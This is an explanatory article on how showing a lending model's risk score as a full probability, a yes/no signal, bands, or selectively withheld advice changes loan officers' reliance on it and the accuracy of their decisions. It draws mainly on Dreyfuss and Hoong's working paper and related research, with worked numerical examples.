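# How the format of AI risk signals affects human reliance in lending decisions

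## Credit decisions, risk scores and the ways a score can be shown

Lenders often use a statistical model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. For some loans, the estimate alone determines the decision. For others, a loan officer decides after reading the application and the model's output. The lender can show the officer the estimate itself, such as a 55% chance of repayment, or only whether the estimate is above or below a cutoff. Officers may act differently on these two displays even when the model and the application are the same, which would change who gets a loan and how many loans default.

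*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), a working paper, provides the most direct evidence on the choice of format. In its experiment, professional loan specialists judged simplified versions of real applications under several formats. Most other research on how people use a model's advice concerns other decisions, or people who have never worked in lending.

### Which loans pass through a person

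Dreyfuss and Hoong report that lenders handle many credit card and car loan applications by algorithm with minimal human oversight, while a person still makes the final decision on mortgages. Upstart, a US company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated. A trade-press report, PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, gives 91% for the third quarter of 2025, citing the company's presentation. Both figures count a loan as fully automated if no one at Upstart intervened, so they don't show how often a partner bank looks at a file.

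In US mortgage lending, by contrast, an automated system issues a recommendation in one of a few categories, and the lender then makes its own decision. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used this separation to study discrimination in approvals. Bhutta and colleagues noted in a 2021 draft of the article that lenders often impose tougher standards than the automated system does. Small business lending also keeps its loan officers, particularly for borrowers about whom "soft" information matters, according to *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a working paper with field evidence from that market. Soft information is the kind an officer picks up in conversation and can't easily enter in a form.

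Some uses of scores fall in between. Wells Fargo, defending one of its scoring algorithms in a class action over alleged discrimination, describes it as a workflow tool that sends riskier applications to more experienced staff. By the bank's account, a person still makes the lending decision.

### The two errors and the break-even cutoff

The officer approves or denies, and the applicant either repays on time or doesn't. Two of the four combinations are mistakes. A false approval is a loan that the borrower fails to repay on time. A false denial is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. (The usual statistical label "false positive" is no help here: Dreyfuss and Hoong use it for a wrongly approved loan, while *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) uses it for a wrongly rejected customer, because there the "positive" event is default.)

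Lenders find out when a borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The same gap affects the models they train on repayment records, because those records cover only people who received a loan.

The two mistakes also cost the lender different amounts. A default costs it the part of the debt that it can't recover, and a false denial costs it the profit on a good loan. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* adjusts the cost of a false denial because the lender can offer the money to someone else, who may default.

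A simple calculation turns these prices into a rule. Let *g* be the gain from a repaid loan, *l* the loss from a default, and *p* the probability that this applicant repays. Count a denial as zero. Approving then brings *g* with probability *p* and costs *l* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*.

Approval pays when this is at least zero, which means *p*(*g* + *l*) ≥ *l*, or

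*p* ≥ *l* / (*l* + *g*).

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the break-even cutoff is a 50% chance of repayment. Dreyfuss and Hoong set up their experiment that way, paying ten cents for every correct decision of either kind. If a loan of 100 instead earns 10 when the borrower repays, and the lender recovers only 40 after a default, the loss is 60 and the cutoff is 60/70, or about 86%. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying falls below that cutoff, and a hundred such loans would on average earn 800 and lose 1,200.

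The cutoff can be higher still. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), a paper on how often bank staff should overrule a credit rating, considers a lender whose interest charge only just covers expected losses. If 5% of borrowers default and each default destroys a fraction λ of the principal *M*, the minimum interest is 0.05λ*M*. If the borrower pays it in advance, a default costs the lender λ*M* minus that interest, or 0.95λ*M*. When these two amounts are put into the formula, λ and *M* cancel, leaving a cutoff of 95%, which is the average repayment rate. Lenders that charge more have a lower cutoff, but a 50% cutoff implies that a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses, which seems far from true of ordinary lending.

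### From an application to a score

A probability score is the model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that an applicant repays on time, so a higher score means a safer applicant. Building such a model requires a large set of past loans with known outcomes. Dreyfuss and Hoong took one of the top models from a public competition and trained it on data from 300,000 applicants to Home Credit, a multinational lender. The data include income, employment, repayment history and credit scores from outside agencies. During training, the model learns which combinations of these details went with repayment, and it can then score new applications.

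Their model reached an AUC of 0.79. This standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, and random scoring would give 0.5. The model ranks applicants much better than chance, but it still scores the defaulter higher in about a fifth of such pairs.

A score that sorts applicants well may still be poorly calibrated. A score is calibrated if, of 100 applicants who score 70, about 70 repay. The 30 who don't repay are not evidence against the score, because a calibrated 70 already accounts for them. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) treats ordering and calibration as the two axes on which to judge a credit rating system, and either can fail without the other. Halving every score keeps applicants in the same order, but someone with a true 90% chance of repaying now scores 45. If everyone gets a 66 in a population where 66 in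 100 repay, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish between applicants.

For this reason, developers often add a separate calibration step. *CredWise* (2026) presents a design for a credit-risk system in which a model takes 18 features of an application and outputs a raw probability of default. A fitted curve then converts the raw probability into a calibrated one without changing the ranking of applications.

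The break-even formula works only with calibrated scores, because it compares a probability with a ratio of money amounts. With calibrated scores, an officer who knew nothing else about the applicant should approve if the score is at or above 100 × *l*/(*l* + *g*). This value is the model-only threshold, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call the "AI-only boundary".

### One applicant, four formats

Take an applicant with a score of 55. The lender could show the officer any of the following.

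| Format | What the officer sees | Scores that produce the same display |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 55 | 55 only |
| Yes/no at 50 | Yes, above 50 | 50 to 100 |
| Yes/no at 70 | No, below 70 | 0 to 69 |
| Three bands, split at 50 and 70 | Middle band | 50 to 69 |

Coarsening replaces the number with a few categories. Its simplest case is the binary signal, a yes or no. The threshold is the score at which the signal switches from no to yes. Dreyfuss and Hoong worded their signal as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above [threshold]", or the matching "No". If the lender words the message as "approve" or "deny" instead, the signal becomes a binary recommendation. A yes signal can be correct even when the right recommendation is "deny". With a signal threshold of 50, the applicant with a 55 gets a yes, but a lender with an 86% cutoff for approval should still refuse the loan unless the officer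 has additional information.

The numeric score omits some information, such as which details of the application lowered it. A yes at a cutoff of 50 omits far more, because the officer can't distinguish this applicant from one who scored 98. The officer can infer only the average repayment rate of everyone who gets a yes. Suppose 80 in 100 applicants above 50 repay, and 45 in 100 applicants below 70. An officer who sees only the signal would then have grounds to treat this applicant as 80% likely to repay with the cutoff at 50, but 45% likely with the cutoff at 70. The three bands are more informative about this applicant, because they narrow the score to a twenty-point range, but they still group a 69 with a 50 and separate it from a 70.

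A lender can combine formats, but they may conflict. *CredWise* produces a calibrated default probability, a yes/no prediction and a risk level of low, medium or high. Converted into repayment scores, its yes/no threshold is 77 and its medium band runs from 70 to 85. Applicants with scores of 80 and 75 would therefore both be labelled "medium" risk, but the first would be predicted to repay and the second to default. *CredWise* states that its bands are not an industry or regulatory standard, so another lender's "medium risk" could cover a different range.

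### Reliance, and what the officer knows that the model doesn't

Reliance is how much a person's decision changes with the model's signal. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. A loan officer may distrust the model and still follow it to avoid an argument with a supervisor.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ways to measure reliance. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the model's. Weight of advice suits numerical estimates and measures how far people move towards the model's estimate, as a fraction of the initial gap. If an officer first puts the chance of repayment at 80%, then sees a score of 55 and settles on 70%, they have moved 10 of a possible 25 points, which gives a weight of 0.4. A yes/no signal contains no number to move towards, so researchers comparing formats have to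 look at the decisions themselves.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the officer and model already agree provide no information about reliance. An officer who already meant to approve a loan, sees that the model recommends approval and then approves it may have ignored the signal. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the model.

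Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, as when an officer who wanted to deny a loan approves it because the model signaled yes, and the borrower defaults. Under-reliance is overriding the model when it is right, as when the officer ignores a yes and denies an applicant who would have repaid. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured such errors objectively. Twenty of them used novices, which is one reason to be careful about applying this literature to experienced loan officers.

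Whether an officer should ever override the model depends on residual human information, meaning what the officer knows about repayment that the score does not already contain. For example, an officer has residual information if the applicant's employer has just called to say that the job will end next month and the model has no access to that call. A low income on the application form is not residual information if the model has already used it, and an officer who marks the applicant down for it again is double-counting. To test whether an officer has residual information, a lender can take applicants who all have a score of 55 and check whether the ones the officer likes repay more often than the ones the officer doesn't. If they don't, the officer's opinion adds nothing to the score, however experienced the officer is.

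High reliance on a good model does not necessarily produce the best decisions. Suppose an officer and a model disagree on 100 applications, and the model is right on 70 of them. The officer has information the model lacks about 20 of the 100, and is right on 15 of those 20. The best policy is to override the model on those 20 and follow it on the other 80, which gives 80 correct decisions. An officer who always follows the model gets 70 right, and one who overrides it on 20 cases chosen at random can expect to get about 62 right.

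The third officer, who overrides at random, has exactly the right level of reliance but the worst results. Guo and colleagues distinguish "reliance loss", which comes from following the model too often, from "discrimination loss", which comes from failing to tell which cases to override. The officer who always follows the model has the first problem, and the third officer has the second. Urging the third officer to rely less on the model would make the results worse, so the two problems need different remedies.

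Their framework also shows why counting over-reliance after the fact can mislead. Even under the best policy, the officer follows the model in 15 cases where it is wrong. The usual count would treat all 15 as over-reliance, although nothing the officer knew could have prevented them. Guo and colleagues instead measure how far people's payoffs fall short of those of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. That seems the better standard for lending, where a false approval can cost several times as much as a false denial.

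### Augmentation and complementarity

Suppose an officer working alone gets 70 out of 100 decisions right, and the model alone gets 80. If the officer gets 76 right with the model's help, that is augmentation, because the person does better with the model than without it. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires the two together to beat the better of them alone, which here means getting more than 80 right. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the team's loss must be strictly lower than either one's loss alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, calls complementarity "synergy".

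A lender could pass the first test and still make more accurate decisions without the officer. This is common in other fields. In an update of that meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, such as the credit scores described here.

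An officer and a model can achieve complementarity, meaning they decide better together than either does alone, only if the officer has residual information that the model lacks. An officer who knows nothing beyond the score can at best match the model. How much residual information officers need also depends on how well they use the model. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes people who misuse the model's advice to some degree. The more their information overlaps with the model's, the narrower the range of model quality in which complementarity is possible. Below that range, the advice makes the person's decisions worse on balance, and above it, the model does better alone.

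## Why a yes/no signal can lead to better decisions than a full probability

A yes/no signal can lead to better decisions than a numeric score, even though the score contains everything in the signal and more. If officers always ignored detail they had no use for, hiding the number could not improve their decisions.

### Why more information should help, and when it doesn't

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. If someone could write a crude report using only a detailed one, a person who updates correctly will do at least as well with the detailed report as with the crude one, whatever the decision. Updating correctly means following Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of repayment before seeing the evidence by how much more common that evidence is among people who repay than among people who default. Proposition 1 of Dreyfuss and Hoong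 gives the same result for loans. If the officer would combine the score correctly with everything else, the lender should show it in full.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies people who reason correctly but must spend effort to investigate. It proves that when there are only two possible outcomes, such as repayment and default, a model's signal can't lower the quality of their decisions, even if they respond by investigating less, as when a loan officer reads less of the file. Quality here excludes the effort saved or spent, and the proof covers a standard class of functions for measuring effort. The result compares having a signal with having none, so it doesn't rank one format above another.

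Blackwell's guarantee that more information never hurts covers only people who update correctly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asked whether it extends to people who err systematically, always turning the same correct probability into the same mistaken one. Among updating rules with this consistency, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and can always help in some decision. When there are only two outcomes, a reluctance to hold beliefs near certainty also avoids harm, but it makes some information useless in every decision.

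His numerical example can be restated in terms of loans. A repaid loan earns 20 and a default loses 30, so a loan is worth approving if the chance of repayment is above 60%. Half of all applicants repay. The model sorts applicants into three equal groups, whose chances of repaying are 0%, 62.5% and 87.5%. The loan officer under-reacts to the model, moving only halfway from the 50% base rate to the model's figure, so her estimates are 25%, 56.25% and 68.75%. She therefore approves only the top group, although the middle group's actual chance of repaying is also above 60%.

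A yes/no signal merges the upper two groups into a single "yes". Their average chance of repaying is 75%. The officer moves her estimate halfway to that figure, reaching 62.5%, and approves them all. The average gain per applicant rises from about 4.6 to 5, which is what a decision-maker who used the full report correctly would earn. The officer still underestimates these applicants' chance of repaying, but the error no longer changes her decision.

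Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that people who under-react to information are never worse off than they would be with none, since the worst they can do is miss an opportunity. People who over-react can end up worse off. With the same gains and losses, an officer who inflates a true 56% chance to 62.5% approves loans that lose money on average, and would have done better without the report.

### The line between approve and deny

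Dreyfuss and Hoong's model starts with two signals about each applicant. The officer's signal, *r*, is the impression the officer forms from the application, and the AI's signal, *s*, is its score. Higher values of either indicate a safer applicant. The two signals may overlap heavily because both can draw on the same income and repayment history.

The lender decides in advance how to turn *s* into a message and tells the officer the rule. The message may be the score itself, one of a few bands, a yes or no, or nothing. A safer score must never produce a worse message. The lender and officer assign the same gain and loss to each loan and differ only in how they turn the evidence into a probability. The lender's method is correct, while the officer's may be wrong in almost any way.

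The argument relies mainly on one restriction, that a better *r* or a better *s* must never make the officer less willing to approve. So if each application is plotted as a point, with *r* on the horizontal axis and *s* on the vertical axis, a single line called the decision boundary separates denials at the lower left from approvals at the upper right.

The slope of the officer's decision boundary shows how the officer weighs the model's score against their own reading. An officer who only follows the score has a flat boundary, and one who ignores it has a vertical boundary. The correct slope depends on residual human information, which is what the officer knows beyond the score. The correct boundary is flat and sits at the model-only threshold if the officer has no such information, but otherwise it slopes downward, because a favorable reading by the officer can make up for a lower score.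 The bias is therefore the gap between the officer's boundary and the correct one, not the slope itself. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this gap the disagreement region, and a correct decision-maker would reverse the officer's decision on every application inside it.

A yes/no signal replaces the officer's line with two cutoffs on *r*. After a yes, the officer approves anyone whose *r* is at least a fairly low value, *r*₁. After a no, the officer requires a higher value, *r*₀. So the officer denies everyone below *r*₁, follows the signal between *r*₁ and *r*₀, and approves everyone at or above *r*₀. A well-placed signal threshold shrinks the disagreement region, but a badly placed one can enlarge it.

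### An officer who averages

In this example with invented numbers, a loan officer averages her own estimate of the chance of repayment with the estimate she gets from the model. Good and bad loans have equal stakes, so she approves a loan if the average is at least 50%. She knows nothing relevant that the model's score doesn't already reflect, so the correct rule is to follow the score. Scores above 50% average 75%, scores below 50% average 30%, and she knows both figures. If she sees only a yes or no, she averages her own estimate with 75% for a yes and 30% for a no.

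| Her own estimate | Score | Decision with the full score | Decision with yes/no at 50 | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | Deny (47.5) | Approve (57.5) | Approve |
| 60 | 45 | Approve (52.5) | Deny (45) | Deny |
| 20 | 90 | Approve (55) | Deny (47.5) | Approve |

The yes/no signal corrects her decisions on the applicants who score 55 and 45. Those scores were too close to 50 to outweigh her own opinion, but the signal groups each with more extreme scores, which makes it strong enough to change her mind. The signal makes her decision worse for the applicant who scores 90, because a 90 was enough to overcome her doubts, but she treats a yes as a 75, which isn't enough.

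The same arithmetic gives her two cutoffs. After a yes, she approves if her own estimate is at least 25, and after a no, only if it is at least 70. If her estimate is between 25 and 70, she follows the signal. All the corrections come from scores between 30 and 75, where she and the model disagree mildly, and all the new mistakes come from scores outside that range, where they disagree sharply.

The new mistakes are rarer if she and the model use much the same information, but each one does more harm. At a score of 55, approving is right 55 times in 100 and denying is right 45 times, so changing a denial to an approval adds 10 correct decisions per 100 such applicants. At a score of 90, approving is right 90 times in 100 and denying only 10 times, so changing an approval to a denial loses 80. One denial at 90 therefore cancels out the gain from eight approvals at 55. A lender would need to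 know how often each kind of disagreement occurs to tell whether the signal helps overall.

### If the lender knew the officer's opinion

If the lender knew the officer's own estimate before choosing what to show, it could avoid this trade-off by setting a separate threshold for each application. By Proposition 2, a suitable yes/no signal would then be strictly better than the full score for any officer who misuses the score, and no other order-preserving message would outperform that signal.

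The averaging officer illustrates the proof. Suppose she puts an applicant at 20, and scores above 50 are spread evenly up to 100. If she sees the score, she approves the applicant when it is 80 or higher. A yes/no signal with a threshold of 80 leads to the same decisions, because scores above 80 average 90, which brings her estimate to 55. If the lender lowers the threshold to 79, the average hardly changes and she still follows the signal, so an applicant with a score of 79 now gets the approval that the score warranted. The lender can lower the threshold as far as 60, where the scores above it average 80 and bring her estimate to exactly 50. Below that threshold, a yes no longer persuades her.

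A threshold of 60 therefore corrects the wrong denials of applicants between 60 and 79, but those between 50 and 59 are still wrongly denied. For an applicant she puts at 40, the lender can lower the threshold to 50 and correct every mistake.

The same method works on an officer who gives the model too much weight. Suppose she would deny an applicant without the model's help, and what she knows about the applicant is unfavorable enough that only a score of at least 65 should change her mind, but a 55 is enough to do so. A yes/no signal with its threshold at 65 groups the 55 with the lower scores, so a no leaves her denial in place, while a yes easily persuades her to approve. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a signal can always fully correct an officer who overweights the model, but can fully correct one who underweights it only if the underweighting is mild.

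The result doesn't apply to officers who ignore the model, because no threshold will change their decisions. Setting a threshold for each application is also awkward, because the lender would have to ask for the officer's opinion before every signal, and the answers would be noisy even if officers had no reason to distort them.

### One threshold for every application

Proposition 3 covers the more realistic case in which the lender must set one threshold without knowing what the officer thinks of each applicant. Changing the threshold then has two effects. For example, the lender might raise it from 50 to 60 for the averaging officer.

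A yes now means an average score of 80 instead of 75, so the officer follows it whenever her own estimate is at least 20, down from 25. A no becomes weaker because it now includes scores in the fifties, so she overrides it at a lower estimate than before. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this change in when she follows the signal the "adherence selection" effect. Applicants who score between 50 and 59 also switch from a yes to a no, which is the "recommendation" effect and matters only when the officer follows the signal. At the best threshold, a small move in either direction gains nothing once both effects are counted.

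Under two conditions, that best threshold lies close to the model-only threshold.

- A small move in the threshold must barely change who follows the signal, either because officers near the margin don't react to it or because few are near the margin.
- Among applicants who score right at the threshold, those whose officers follow the signal must be about as good a bet as the rest.

If the threshold hardly affects who follows, only the recommendation effect remains. If the officers who follow are also looking at typical applicants, the right recommendation for those applicants is the right one for applicants in general, which the model-only threshold gives by definition. The condition about typical applicants always holds when officers have no residual information, because their opinions then don't distinguish good loans from bad ones at a given score.

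Dreyfuss and Hoong expect both conditions to hold in many settings. They think people are unlikely to respond differently to thresholds of 50 and 52. They also argue that some of the people who ignore the signal have very high opinions of the applicant and others have very low ones, so leaving them out shouldn't shift the average much. In their simulations, the best threshold was usually at or near the model-only threshold across a wide range of biases.

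The approximation can be loose. The proposition bounds the distance between the two thresholds by a constant times the size of the departures from the two conditions, and the constant grows as the payoff curve gets flatter around its peak. When the curve is flat, the best threshold could be many points away, but the lender loses little by missing it. The proof also assumes that the payoff curve has a single interior peak, which rules out cases where the best policy is to show nothing.

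Both conditions may be hard to meet in ordinary lending. Suppose that, for the lender whose gains and losses put the break-even cutoff at 86, scores above 86 average 93 and those below average 70. An officer who averages as before approves after a yes if her own estimate is at least 79. After a no, she would need an estimate of 102, so she always denies. The only officers who ignore the signal are therefore pessimists who deny after a yes. If officers have some residual information, the applicants whose officers follow the signal are better than average for their score, and the best threshold is below 86. Even without residual information, many officers' estimates may lie near 79, so a small move in the threshold could change quite a few decisions.

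A more basic limit is that Proposition 3 compares yes/no thresholds only with one another. Proposition 2 shows that a yes/no signal beats the full score, but only for a lender who knows the officer's opinion. No proposition shows that a single threshold at the model-only value beats the full score when the lender lacks that knowledge. None could without further assumptions, because the averaging officer decides better with the yes/no signal on some applicants and worse on others. Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge this and call the question empirical, which is why they ran an experiment with loan specialists.

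### Automation neglect and correlation neglect

The propositions don't depend on why officers misuse a score, but the size of any gain does. Automation neglect means giving the model's signal less weight than it deserves. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe it with a formula from the economist David Grether, which is easiest to read in terms of odds:

believed odds of repayment = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*g*₁(*r*|*s*) / *g*₀(*r*|*s*)] × [*f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*)]^α

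Here *p* is the share of all applicants who repay. The last ratio is how common this score is among repayers relative to defaulters. The middle ratio makes the same comparison for the officer's own signal, but only among applicants with that score, so it measures what the signal adds to the score. The exponent α is the weight on the model. At α = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Below 1 the model gets too little weight (automation neglect), and above 1 it gets too much (automation bias).

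Suppose half of applicants repay, and the model gives one applicant a score of 80, which corresponds to a ratio of 4. The officer also has bad news about the applicant that the model lacks, with a ratio of 1/3. The correct odds of repayment are 4/3, or a 57% chance. With α = 0.5, the model's ratio shrinks from 4 to 2, so the odds fall to 2/3 and the officer estimates a 40% chance. If wrongly approving a loan is as bad as wrongly denying one, the officer denies a loan that should be approved.

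When the officer has no residual information, the middle ratio in the formula is always 1, so the officer's own signal drops out. Automation neglect then pulls the officer towards the base rate, not towards a personal opinion of the applicant. If two-thirds of applicants repay and α is 0.5, the officer approves anyone who scores above 33, regardless of the impression the application made. The decision boundary stays flat but is at the wrong height. Dreyfuss and Hoong write that automation neglect can also produce the tilted boundary of their main simulation, but under this version of the formula, it can do so only if the officer also gives their own opinion too much weight.

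Correlation neglect means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Dreyfuss and Hoong gave participants a standard puzzle about it. Ann and Bob, who are equally good judges, each estimate the weight of a bucket and tell Charlie, who never sees it. Ann says 70 and Charlie says 40. Many people average the two and answer 55. The correct answer is 40, because Charlie's figure already averages Ann's estimate with Bob's, which must have been 10. A loan officer who double-counts an applicant's low income makes the same mistake.

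In the simulation, the officer's signal and the model's signal have a correlation of 0.8 among applicants with the same outcome, but the officer treats this correlation as 0. Two-thirds of applicants repay, wrongly approving an applicant is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and the officer's signal adds no information beyond the model's. The correct decision boundary is therefore flat at 50 whatever the officer's signal, while the boundary the officer uses is much steeper because it varies with that signal.

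The simulation's settings imply large errors in some individual cases. If the application alone suggests a 40% chance of repayment and the score is 55, the correct estimate is 55%. The officer treats the two figures as separate warnings because both are below the base rate of 67%, and combines them into an estimate of about 29%. A yes signal with a cutoff of 50 would instead raise the officer's estimate from 40% to about 70%. The officer follows the yes/no signal whenever their initial estimate is between roughly 22% and 89%, which covers most applicants. Dreyfuss and Hoong find that the remaining losses are in the tails.

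The overall effect is smaller than those examples suggest. If correlation neglect is the officer's only mistake, the same settings give about 84.3% correct decisions with the full score, 85.4% with the yes/no signal, and 85.5% for someone who simply follows the model. The yes/no signal recovers nearly all of the loss, but the loss is only about one decision in a hundred. It is this small because the large shifts in the officer's decision boundary occur where there are few applicants. The format would probably make a large difference only if officers made other or bigger errors.

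The limited evidence on causes supports the same conclusion. In the experiment, the specialists' answers to the bucket puzzle didn't predict how much they gained from coarsening. But specialists who showed more automation neglect on a separate puzzle gained more. Neither puzzle was about loans, so a specialist's answers may be a poor guide to how they read an application.

### Where the argument can fail

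The case for coarsening assumes that officers take a yes roughly at face value. Formally, the belief after a yes must be some weighted average of the beliefs that the officer would have held after each score in that range. Dreyfuss and Hoong know of no commonly used model that breaks this rule, but people might. An officer could find a bare yes less convincing than a number, or could obey it because it sounds like an instruction. If the averaging officer gave a yes only a quarter of the weight and her own opinion the rest, the applicant with an estimate of 40 and a score of 55 would end up at 48.75, and she would deny the loan just as she did with the full score. (A rival model by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) handles people's response to the format differently and reaches different conclusions about when coarsening pays.)

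Officers may also sort numbers into broad categories on their own. *Coarse categories in a complex world* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon, 2026) found that stock prices respond to earnings announcements in an S-shape around category thresholds, and that this pattern is stronger for companies that are hard to value. Experiments with individual investors also supported the explanation that people think in coarse categories. If loan officers do the same, an officer who already treats 55 as a pass has little to gain from a yes/no signal with a threshold of 50. An officer whose own pass mark is 70 could gain more, because the lender's threshold would replace their own.

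The model also assumes that officers approve whenever their estimate is on one side of a threshold and deny whenever it is on the other. In one of the datasets that Guo and colleagues examined, no fixed rule connected people's probability estimates with their yes/no decisions. Most of the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment were more consistent and switched decisions at about 50%. Inconsistency could make a yes/no signal either more or less useful than the full probability. If the averaging officer puts an applicant at 50, a score of 55 moves her estimate to 52.5, where a lapse could easily flip her decision, while a yes moves it to 62.5, farther from the threshold. If the score is 90, the full probability would move her estimate to 70, so the yes leaves her closer to the threshold.

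The gap between the two boundaries counts as a bias only if officers had the information they needed to find the correct one. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) criticizes studies that diagnose over-reliance in participants who never learned the base rate, because even a rational person couldn't have worked out the right answer without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong avoid this problem by telling participants what share of applicants repay and how the model's scores differ between repayers and defaulters. If a bank shows its officers only a number, they may misread it because they lack that information, in which case an explanation might help as much as a cruder display.

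Officers in the model care only about whether the loan turns out well. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) instead considers people for whom a mistake is worse if they made it against the machine's advice. This difference changes which messages a designer should send.

Finally, a single cutoff may not be the best way to simplify a probability. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes earlier theory on how an informed party should disclose what it knows to a decision-maker. The best policies often sort cases into coarse groups, which are intervals when the decision-maker has private information, but the summary does not limit the number of groups to two. The averaging officer does better with bands split at 50 and 80. A score of 90 falls in the top band, which averages 90, so she correctly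 approves the applicant she put at 20, and she still gets the other two right. The extra band also has a drawback, because the middle band averages only 65. If she puts an applicant at 30 and the score is 55, a plain yes would bring her average to 52.5 and she would approve the loan, but the middle band brings it to only 47.5 and she denies it.

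## What it costs a loan officer to depart from a recommendation

An officer may have her own reasons to stay close to the model's recommendation. If she approves an applicant whom the model marked "deny" and the borrower defaults, the file shows that she was warned, whereas a default after an "approve" looks like bad luck. Because some mistakes are worse for her than others, she could estimate every probability correctly and still decide badly for the lender. The argument for coarsening as a remedy for biased beliefs assumes instead that she wants exactly what the lender wants and errs only in estimating the chance of repayment.

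### An extra loss for erring against the advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this with an officer who feels the lender's losses, *l* for a false approval and *g* for a false denial, plus an extra loss if her mistake went against the recommendation. Let *a* be the extra loss from a false approval after a "deny", and *b* the extra loss from a false denial after an "approve". Her beliefs are correct, so she gives the recommendation the correct weight as evidence, and the extra losses change only her cutoff for approval.

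| What the model recommends | Her cutoff | Equal stakes (*l* = *g* = 1) | *l* = 60, *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *l* / (*l* + *g*) | 50% | 86% |
| Deny | (*l* + *a*) / (*l* + *a* + *g*) | 67% | 92% |
| Approve | *l* / (*l* + *g* + *b*) | 33% | 75% |

Suppose a loan officer feels twice as bad about an error when she went against the model's recommendation as when she followed it. Suppose also that wrongly approving a loan and wrongly denying one are equally bad for the lender. The model recommends denial, and the officer, having taken that into account, correctly estimates a 60% chance that the applicant will repay. The lender would want the loan approved because the chance is above 50%, but the officer denies it because she needs a chance above 67% to go against the recommendation. Among 100 such applicants, she makes the right decision for about 40 instead of 60.

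Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, offers a psychological basis for the doubling. It holds that people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains. If the recommendation is the reference point, an officer who follows it neither gains nor loses, whatever happens. An officer who departs from it can do either, and she weighs the possible loss more heavily than the possible gain. When losses count double, her choices match the cutoffs in the table.

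The other basis is institutional. Audits and complaints tend to follow bad outcomes, and someone who ignored advice fares worse in them. The paper notes that this pressure is often one-sided. A manager who hires a poor worker against a recommendation has to explain it, while nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done. Lending has the same asymmetry, so *a* is probably much larger than *b*. Officers would then rarely approve an applicant after a "deny" but would still feel fairly free to refuse one after an "approve".

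As the officer's extra losses from wrongly departing from a recommendation grow, she follows recommendations more often, and the lender's results get worse or stay the same. In the limit, she departs only when she is certain the recommendation is wrong. The effect is strongest on hard cases, because either decision could easily turn out wrong and agreeing with the model is safer for her.

The officer bears a fixed burden for overriding, such as writing a memo or getting a second signature, even when she turns out to be right. With equal stakes of 1, a burden of 0.5 for overriding a "deny" raises the probability of repayment she requires to 75%. At a burden of 1, she would have no reason to approve even an applicant she knew would repay.

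### Withholding advice when the model is unsure

The paper's main remedy is to give no recommendation on some applications. An invented example illustrates the possible effect. Half of all applicants repay, and wrongly approving an applicant is as bad as wrongly rejecting one. The officer's own evidence gives each applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, and it points to the correct outcome 80 times in 100. The model has strong evidence on half the applications, which it scores at 95 or 5, but its scores on the rest are 55 or 45, barely better than guessing. Among applicants with the same outcome, the officer's evidence is independent of the model's.

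If we also assume that the same error hurts her four times as much when she departs from the recommendation as when she follows it, her cutoff is 80% after a "deny" and 20% after an "approve".

| What she sees | Correct per 100, no extra loss | Correct per 100, fourfold loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Approve or deny on every application | 80 | 75 |
| The full score | 87.5 | 75 |
| Advice on the clear half, silence on the rest | 87.5 | 87.5 |

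If the loan officer puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 80% and the model scores the applicant at 45, combining the two correctly gives a 77% chance, and she should approve the loan. But she reads a 45 as a "deny" even if the screen shows only the number, and her cutoff for approving against a "deny" is 80%. She ends up following the model on every application, including the half where its score carries almost no information, so her decisions are worse than they would be without it.

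Withholding the model's recommendation on the unclear half of cases fixes this because the officer then has no recommendation to defy. She returns to a 50% cutoff on those cases and gets 80 in 100 right. On the clear half, she follows the model and gets 95 in 100 right. Her average across both halves is 87.5 in 100, compared with 80 when she decides alone and 75 for the model alone.

An officer without the extra loss makes 7.5 more correct decisions when selective advice replaces constant yes/no advice, because she can infer from the absence of advice that the model is uncertain. An officer with the extra loss makes 12.5 more.

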